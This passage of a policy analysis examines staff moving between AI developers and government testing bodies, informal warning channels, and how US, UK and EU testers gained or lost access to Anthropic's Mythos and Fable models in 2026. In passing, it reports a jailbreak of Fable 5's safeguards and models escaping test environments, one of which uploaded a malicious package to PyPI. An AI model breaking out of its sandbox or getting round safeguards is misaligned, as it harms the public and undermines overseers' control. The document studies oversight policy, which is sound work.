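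Arvind Raman, who became director of NIST three weeks before Fall resigned, has since run CAISI as well. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent CAISI director within weeks. In November the centre still had none, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

CAISI's evaluators kept testing models throughout, so the damage to early warning is easy to exaggerate. But developers have probably lacked a stable contact with whom they could raise uncomfortable findings in confidence. Anthropic staff considering government jobs have also seen that a person can lose one in the first week because of a former employer, which probably makes it harder to recruit from the most safety-minded developers.

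### Officials who join developers

Developers have been hiring from government steadily, for several different purposes.

Some of the new employees know how policy is made. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, told Axios in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he will work on the company's policy on frontier AI and its internal governance, and that he often criticises both the industry and the government. According to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, Anthropic has hired at least four former Biden administration officials, including Joel Meyer, who held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, and Tarun Chhabra, formerly of the National Security Council. Meyer now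 runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.

Others come from defence and intelligence. A former head of the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, joined Anthropic in May to work on long-term questions (Washington Technology, *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon had closed that office in 2025 and later reopened a smaller version, so the government had already let some of the expertise go. By November developers were also recruiting from US intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

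Most of these people had no power over the company that hired them, so the usual worry that an official will go easy on a future employer hardly applies. Better protection against spies is also in the public interest. But government loses people who understand both AI and security at a time when it has few of them.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company, while he remained a senior technical adviser at CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. According to a footnote in the announcement, he will take no part in CAISI's work related to OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation.

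A good argument for the appointment is that the committee can now draw on someone who has evaluated frontier models for two administrations and openly regards catastrophic risk from AI as possible. He may get OpenAI to act on a danger sooner than any regulator could. But the arrangement does not improve the government's early warning. If the committee learned in confidence that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment, the member who advises the US testing institute would presumably be unable to tell the institute.

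### Research on the revolving door

An official who hopes for a better-paid job in the private sector may have reason to be a tough and skilful enforcer, if employers want expertise, or a lenient one, if they reward favours. Studies of other industries have tested both theories.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) supports the first theory. The study covers 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and compares case outcomes according to whether the lawyers later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC. Overall, the lawyers who left for such firms had got tougher results, though narrower tests found some signs of leniency in particular groups. The main finding doesn't prove that ambition made anyone tougher, because the ablest lawyers may both win more and receive more job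 offers.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied American financial firms that hired former regulators. Measures of the firms' risk tended to fall after the hires, and there was little sign that regulators had done the firms favours beforehand. This fits the idea that firms hire former officials to improve their risk controls, though a firm that has already decided to become more cautious might also hire one.

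The best evidence of favouritism comes from patent examiners. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) uses US patent office records to compare how examiners treated applications from firms that later hired them with how they treated other applications. Examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers. They also granted more to other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Other inventors later cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications. Because the study compares many decisions by the same examiner, differences in talent are a less likely explanation for the results.

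Contacts in government are worth money apart from any expertise that comes with them. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% on average. They knew as much about policy as before, so the fall must largely come from losing their contact.

These results can all be true because the jobs differ. An SEC lawyer wins or loses cases in public, so law firms can see how good the lawyer is. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that hardly anyone checks. Officials who deal with frontier developers resemble the lawyer in some ways and the examiner in others. An AISI evaluator who breaks a model's safeguards can often publish the work, and developers want to hire people with that skill. But outsiders cannot see much of what evaluators and regulators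 decide, such as how hard to press a developer about a vague answer or whether to call a result "concerning". CAISI's halt on reports about named American models makes this problem worse by leaving its staff fewer ways to show their skill in public.

The number of possible employers also matters. An evaluator who wants to stay close to frontier models has only a handful of private employers to choose from, far fewer than a patent examiner has, and may be testing several of them. If an evaluator treated one leniently, nobody could show it with the patent study's method, because an institute that tests about two models a month makes too few comparable decisions. The lack of a proven case of favouritism at the three bodies is therefore only mildly reassuring.

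Most of this research concerns officials who leave government. There is less evidence about people who join from industry, although their movement matters most for early warning. Regulators' lack of knowledge is an established problem, while favouritism by recruits is only a plausible one, so the reasonable course is to keep hiring from developers and set strict rules about what the recruits may decide.

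### Recusal, cooling-off periods and share sales

All three bodies have rules on recusal (staying out of a decision), cooling-off periods (limits on what someone can do for a set time after changing jobs) and divestment (selling shares or other investments). These rules mostly come from general laws and codes for public servants.

| | Links to a company | Shares | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
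| AI Office | Staff must declare a personal interest that could impair their independence, and their superiors can take them off the matter | Staff may not hold a stake in a supervised company that could impair their independence | Staff must report new jobs for two years, and the Commission can forbid one or set conditions |
| AISI | Civil servants must declare interests, and managers decide who steps aside | Decided case by case | Senior staff may need approval for new jobs for two years, others normally for one |
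| CAISI | New staff normally stay out of matters involving anyone who employed them in the past year | Staff must sell or stay out of matters that affect the investment | Nobody may ever represent a company to the government on a specific matter they personally handled; senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year |

Recusal works well in a large agency that oversees thousands of companies, but in a small one that oversees about five, it keeps an official out of much of the agency's work. If Burns had stayed and had to avoid Anthropic for a year, the director of CAISI would have had no say over the company whose model had alarmed the government that month. Christiano's recusal covers every model evaluation, presumably because bad news about a competitor's model could also benefit OpenAI. The centre therefore nominally keeps its best-known expert but can't use him for its main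 job, evaluating models, which is also the work he knows best.

A one-year limit is also awkward for AI. Developers' methods change within months, so a government recruit who must stay away from a former employer for a year can't help with that company while the knowledge is fresh, though the recruit can still help with competitors that work in similar ways. For an evaluator who leaves government, a year is long enough that the institute will have replaced many of the tests the evaluator knew before the evaluator may lobby old colleagues. But the American limit on lobbying doesn't stop a former evaluator from privately advising a developer, from the first day, about how the government tests its models.

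Shares can create a stronger conflict than a former job, because their value depends on what officials do next. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, a decision he told The New York Times was "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. Between those valuations, a £10,000 stake would have grown to more than £2 million, ignoring any new shares the company issued. Few researchers with a mortgage could afford to give that up, so strict divestment rules may keep out the people an institute wants. The US reduces the cost slightly by letting federal employees postpone the tax on investments they sell to avoid a conflict.

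Rules about employers and shares can miss looser ties. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a senior technology adviser to President Biden had hired staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Both the adviser and the staff had links to a nonprofit that a major Anthropic investor had funded, and some people called this a conflict of interest. The officials may have just believed in the policies, which many people without such ties also supported. But the concern could arise even if none of them had worked for Anthropic or owned its shares, and a rule about recent employers wouldn't have covered it.

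AISI's advertisement also mentions people who join on secondment, meaning another organisation lends them for a time and usually takes them back. A researcher on loan from a university poses little difficulty. One from a developer would know the company's current methods better than any former employee could, but would have to decide how hard to test its models while expecting to return there.

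## Briefings, meetings and personal contacts

Developers tell governments a good deal in calls and meetings that no law requires, and people who have worked on both sides know whom to call. A safety researcher may phone an evaluator at a testing institute about an odd result. A policy manager may brief officials before a release, and in a crisis the chief executive may speak to a minister. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that the institute is in "daily conversation" with industry partners, including Anthropic, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The AI Office's compliance dialogues are a more organised version of these contacts, and since August 2026 the office has been able to follow them up with formal powers.

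People tend to say more in conversation than in a filing that lawyers have to check. On the phone, an engineer can say that a result looks strange but may turn out to be nothing, and an official can ask what the engineer would test next. Near misses, which developers don't have to report as incidents, can also come up this way.

Calls are also fast. In the earlier example, an engineer discovers on 6 April that a model can escape its test environment. If the company's head of safety calls AISI that evening, the institute learns of it three days before New York's reporting deadline and 15 days before California's. The head of safety can make the call whether or not the event meets the definition of an incident.

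Personal contact can get two sides talking again after a dispute. In April 2026, Anthropic was fighting the US government in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. On 17 April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Bessent was worried about what Claude Mythos could do to the financial system. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles took this concern seriously and helped reopen communication with the company.

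### The phone call before the export controls

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer and went only to trusted partners. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release of Fable several times and met no objection. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the US government had helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

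Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials on 11 June about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned the finding, that the officials suggested telling Bessent, and that Jassy and Bessent spoke the same day. Amazon and at least five other companies, which Axios doesn't name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

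Bessent had led the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks, and a source told Axios that companies trust him as a sober figure. This probably explains why the warning went to the Treasury and not to CAISI, whose job is to test models.

On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the US as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy's call, it had switched off both models for everyone.

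Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a Washington Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review, says officials had been considering sanctions for weeks. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more had received it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly ended the company's access, but officials at the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA wanted export controls, while others urged caution. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also links the decision to this suspected Chinese access. On these accounts, part of the government already wanted export controls before Amazon's finding prompted the decision.

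The finding seems to have been minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon's method had got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic chose those tests, but more than 100 independent security experts took a similar view in an open letter, according to Kahn's *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (2026).

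Anthropic had already told officials on the Friday that other available models could do the same, but didn't persuade them. A method that unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities would have been an emergency, and waiting a week to check the company's claim could have been harmful. But a short pause would have given CAISI time to try the method on a few older models, which it could probably have done over a weekend.

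The call reached the government faster than any legally required report would have. SB 53 didn't require Amazon to report a weakness in another company's model. Anthropic probably had no duty to report it either, since nobody had been hurt and the model hadn't deceived its developer. If the finding had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline, counted from 11 June, would have fallen on 26 June, when the models had already been offline for two weeks. Even so, the warning came two days after the release it concerned.

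### How the controls were lifted

Anthropic's technical staff met officials online over the weekend and then flew to Washington. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined a working meeting at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

Anthropic also changed its negotiators. Kahn reports that Amodei took part in the first calls, then left the negotiations to others. They included cofounder Tom Brown and head of policy Sarah Heck, who had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

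On 26 June, Lutnick let a limited group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. His letter cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The next day, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

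By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask the main model to do. It blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity and to work with it on future model releases, according to a letter from Lutnick described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

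Anthropic's own promises go further. The company has promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks, and send them its misuse reports before publication. These promises should make future warnings less dependent on who is on a call. But they apply to only one company, and Anthropic made them while it was trying to get its main product back on sale.

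### What CAISI contributed

CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little effect on the decision. It describes people with access to the president competing for influence, including Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In its account, Lutnick was apparently less important, although his department issued the order.

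In the administration's account, CAISI played a larger part. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's function, according to S&P Global (2026).

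Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of what happened next. CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and, according to the company, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, its tests were an odd reason to withdraw Fable. The tests might still have supported controls on Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried officials regardless of Fable's safeguards. Outsiders can't settle this, because officials had told CAISI that same month to stop publishing its assessments.

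Kessler also said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence, which other departments don't have to formally approve. The procedure therefore did not require anyone to consider CAISI's results. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to CAISI.

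Jassy's conversation with Bessent apparently influenced events more than CAISI did, even though CAISI had access to the model, the technical staff to judge it and a director in the same department as Lutnick. CAISI mattered more once officials wanted a way to lift the controls, because Fall led technical meetings and his staff could check whether the new safeguards worked.

### AISI's links within government

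AISI can't compel developers either, but it has better connections to the people who make decisions. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so a worrying test result can reach the prime minister without passing through layers of officials. In September 2025 the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on defending their networks. If AISI finds that a new model is much better at hacking, the centre can warn hospitals and power companies.

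Transformer's judgement that AISI has more influence than CAISI is plausible, but no decision like the one in June has tested it. Britain has not had to choose publicly between a leading developer's product and its own institute's findings. Such links can also depend on one person. If Leung left, AISI would lose its most direct line to the prime minister unless her successor got both her jobs.

### CAISI's move towards the White House

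In October 2026, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to The Information, as relayed by CNA. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leadership closer to decisions on AI. By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press.

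The June case lends some support to this argument, because an evaluator who reports to the decision-makers has a better chance of correcting them before they send a letter. The AP reports that supporters also argue the change could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Critics told the AP that the White House could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Developers might also speak less freely to evaluators who work for the officials deciding whether to restrict their products.

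Events in 2026 support the critics. According to The Information's report, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI around April. The Wall Street Journal story *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, published in Hindustan Times, reports that Cairncross was among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing in June, and that a White House security memo that month left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. So White House officials were apparently already helping to run CAISI when it had so little say over Fable.

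A legal duty to consider CAISI's assessment before restricting a model, and to record any reasons for departing from it, would address the problem more directly. The centre could then stay in the Commerce Department, and its staff would have some protection if their findings were unwelcome.

### What informal contact costs

In a phone call, the caller chooses what to say and whom to tell. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models were a concern. The export controls covered only Anthropic's models. An administration official told Axios that other models hadn't reached Mythos's level, so officials may have considered the broader concern and rejected it. But a caveat can also easily get lost when one official relays a phone call to another. Developers also choose what to report in friendly daily calls, and can mention nine results while leaving out a tenth.

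Conversations also leave little for others to check. The two sides disagree about basic facts of the June dispute. Sacks said that Amodei had refused to act and that the administration imposed the controls reluctantly (Fortune, 2026).

| Disputed point | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The first warning on 12 June | Officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes |
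| The request | Amodei refused to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable | The government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness |
| Amodei's availability | He was slow to make himself available | He was on the phone within 75 minutes |
| The suspected telecommunications company | Anthropic took days to identify the extra recipients of Mythos | It didn't withhold the name |

A dated note of each call would resolve most of this and show how much notice the AI Office really had of OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer incidents.

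People without the right contacts are at a disadvantage. A hospital security team that found the same weakness in Fable could hardly have reached the treasury secretary that afternoon. Kahn also argues that Anthropic had weaker ties to the administration than its competitors did. Anthropic had hired several Biden administration officials, whereas OpenAI's president had become the largest donor to a political fund supporting Trump. Anthropic has since hired former Trump officials and a lobbying firm with Republican connections. Sacks denied that the controls had anything to do with the earlier Pentagon dispute, and the worry about Chinese access is a separate reason for them. But when so much happens in private, a company treated harshly can't easily tell whether the cause was its model or its politics.

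Competitors have reason to dislike this too. OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request that June, and its chief executive Sam Altman objected to officials "picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Both companies asked for a regular process to replace case-by-case decisions. In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

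Contacts can also disappear when people change jobs. Axios reported in June that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, were planning to leave. Fall, who had led the technical meetings with Anthropic, resigned on 20 July. Developer staff who had built trust with these three had to start again with somebody else.

### Keeping records without losing candour

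Defenders of informal contact reply that people speak openly only if they can do so in confidence. Amazon, for example, said that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of these discussions. If every call became public, companies would put a lawyer on the line and engineers would keep half-formed worries to themselves. Publishing details of an unfixed weakness could also help attackers.

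This is a good reason to keep the content of a call secret, but a much weaker reason to hide that the call took place. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June.

The European Commission publishes lists of meetings that its commissioners and managers hold with lobbyists, and British ministers publish details of their outside meetings every quarter. Each entry gives the date, the people and the general subject. These registers are meant for lobbying and may not cover an engineer's call to an evaluator, so testing institutes and regulators would need to extend them. They could delay publishing an entry by a few months if its timing would reveal an unreleased model.

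A written follow-up preserves what people said in a call or meeting. In many proceedings, the US Federal Communications Commission requires people who argue a case to its officials in person to file a summary within two business days, and lets them keep confidential details out of the public version. An official who takes a call about a dangerous model could similarly send the caller a half-page summary the next day, let the caller correct it, and pass a copy to the testing institute. After Jassy's call, such a note would have recorded his wider concern about other developers' models and given CAISI something definite to test. The note should come after the call, so that nobody delays a warning to get the wording right.

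The law would have to protect call notes from public disclosure, or people would avoid writing them. California and New York already exempt developers' summaries of internal-use risks from public records requests, and they could do the same for the technical parts of call notes.

A shared vocabulary would reduce misunderstandings during the call. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much a method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. The developer shouldn't make the final decision on its own score, and CAISI or AISI would be well placed to check it.

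Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. Governments could match this with a duty desk that has one published phone number and at least two trained people on each shift. Callers then wouldn't need to know anyone personally, and the contact wouldn't be lost when someone resigned.

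## What happens to access and influence when the channels are few

In 2026 the EU had legal power over developers but few close contacts inside them, while the UK had good contacts but no legal power. Both had trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos models, at different times and apparently for different reasons.

### The EU and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic briefed the Federal Reserve, the US Treasury, CISA and the Bank of England about Claude Mythos Preview, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*. The European Central Bank called eurozone banks together to alert them to the risks, but had received no equivalent briefing. AISI had access to the model and published its results on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced it.

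Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contacts with Anthropic, and only Germany's BSI said it was in talks with the company. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that the talks gave BSI some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic.

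Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, argued that the EU was sidelined because Anthropic hadn't put the model on the market. The Decoder points out that under EU guidelines even internal use can count as placing a model on the market, if it is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. Even under that reading, the AI Office could not have enforced anything before 2 August.

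On 27 April, members of the European Parliament from several parties wrote to Virkkunen to demand that Europe take part in Project Glasswing. The next day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the Commission still had no access. In early May, Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss the model with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). By mid-May, the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI, meanwhile, had offered the Commission its own hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being asked.

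Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access in late May, and the two sides then spent months arguing about its type and scope, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). During the talks, the model they had started with went out of date when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Everyone who already had Mythos Preview could upgrade that day, ITPro reported, but ENISA could not because it didn't have Preview. The June export controls then cut off foreign users, and the position of foreign institutions remained uncertain even after the US government eased the controls.

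On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The day before, Anthropic had also published a review of four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA's testers therefore began work after Anthropic had made the model's misbehaviour public.

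### Britain loses a model and gets access back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI to test. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model, and that comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same time, a generally available version of the same model with stricter safeguards. AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but its safeguards block much of the hacking work that evaluators want to measure.

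De Zoete, AISI's director, told a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad, as enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* noted.

On 24 September Politico reported a likely reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports a senior official saying the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report is in Business Standard's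 *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The date of the request isn't public, so Anthropic may have received it before deciding about Mythos 5.1 or may have guessed what the US government wanted.

The extent of the restriction is also unclear. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that around the same time AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro linked the White House request to these models, but neither company confirmed that AISI had lacked access to them.

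On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it. Narayan, however, spoke of having "retained" access, and The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost it more widely. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google wasn't one of the two companies in the reported request. His speech alone was therefore weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing models again.

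The November releases are better evidence. AISI tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them on 9 November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). From 10 to 13 November, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's published results don't cover GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model OpenAI launched alongside Astra.

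In September, The Next Web suggested that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception or the start of a policy. It now looks like an exception, but one the US government could repeat. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the new arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

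### How early each authority got in

The lead times below run from the first day an authority is known to have had the model (or, in the American case, a briefing on it) to its release.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI | ENISA | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Positive, length not public | No access known | Positive, length not public |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June | Positive, length not public | −93 days | Some weeks |
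| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Negative, with no access by day 9 | Negative, with no access by day 9 | Probably positive |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Positive, length not public | About −7 days | Not public |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Positive, length not public | Not public | Not public |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | About 7 days | Not public | Not public |

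AISI has published test dates that allow readers to calculate the timing of pre-release testing only for GPT-6.2 Astra. For the other models, "pre-release testing" could mean three months or three days.

Knowing about a model is also different from having access to it. European officials could read Anthropic's system card on 7 April, 63 days before the public release of Fable 5, and AISI's results 57 days before it. They had plenty of notice that a model with these abilities existed, but for 93 days after the release of Mythos 5 they had no way to check what they had read or ask questions of their own.

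ENISA received its first Mythos model about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In February AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to ActuIA. If that trend held, the best models' hacking abilities had roughly doubled by the time ENISA received the model.

### Who got access, and why

Officials and commentators have offered several explanations for these differences. Here is how five of them fit the main events.

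| Explanation | April: AISI gets Mythos Preview, the EU doesn't | September: ENISA gets Mythos 5 | September: AISI and ENISA miss Mythos 5.1 | November: AISI tests new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reputation | Fits | Weak fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Personal ties | Fits | Weak fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Legal power | Doesn't fit | Partly fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Fear of leaks | Partly fits | Fits the long talks | Weak fit | Doesn't fit |
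| US government pressure | Unclear | Fits the delay | Fits | Fits |

Technical reputation alone doesn't seem to decide which testers get and keep access. The Decoder uses it to explain the April gap, saying that AISI had a strong technical team and had tested at least 16 models, while the EU had no body that could deal with Anthropic at the same technical level. But AISI was no less skilled by September, when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from it while sharing the model with American organisations. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, remarked at the time that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

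Personal ties are hard to separate from reputation, because a recruit from a developer brings both skill and contacts among former colleagues. If ties explained access, access would survive as long as people kept talking. The UK government signed a partnership agreement with Anthropic in February 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. De Zoete described daily conversations with the company in the same month that AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1, so good relations were not enough to secure it.

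Higher-level ties may have helped to restore access. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of leading developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Narayan is a minister describing his own success, but the sequence of events supports his account.

The argument that legal power secured ENISA's access to Mythos rests on timing. In May, Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to the model if needed. Anthropic made its offer to ENISA later that month, and ENISA got the model 39 days after the powers took effect. The prospect of compulsion may well have made Anthropic readier to negotiate. Punto Informatico goes further and presents ENISA's tests as one of the first applications of Article 55 of the AI Act. But that article sets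 out developers' duties, and the Commission attributed the access to "constructive engagement", not to its separate power to evaluate models.

If legal power had been decisive, the Commission could have insisted on access to Mythos 5.1 too, but there is no public sign that it tried. Anthropic could hardly have argued that the underlying model had never reached the market, because Fable 5.1, which is built on the same model, was on general sale.

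Fear of leaks probably affected the terms of access to Mythos Preview more than the choice of who received it. A developer that mainly feared leaks would be expected to restrict a dangerous model to a few secure recipients and haggle over conditions. The EU talks fit this quite well. Regnier said in April that cybersecurity concerns still had to be resolved, and in May he gave reporters no details of how EU bodies would protect a model they received. But by then Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to roughly 160 organisations, including the South Korean company that worried American officials, and it is hard to believe that all of them were more secure than BSI.

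US pressure best explains what happened from September. As this explanation predicts, foreign authorities lost access together regardless of their skill, American ones kept it, and access returned when the US government changed its position. GPT-6 Astra fits less well, since AISI had access before release and ENISA about a week afterwards. The US government may have finished its own review in time, or its policy may have been less consistent than the official claimed.

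Pressure from Washington explains less of what happened in April, because nothing public suggests that American officials picked Britain over the EU. They did at some point approve a list of organisations for early access to Mythos, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* reported that Anthropic would first deploy Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government".

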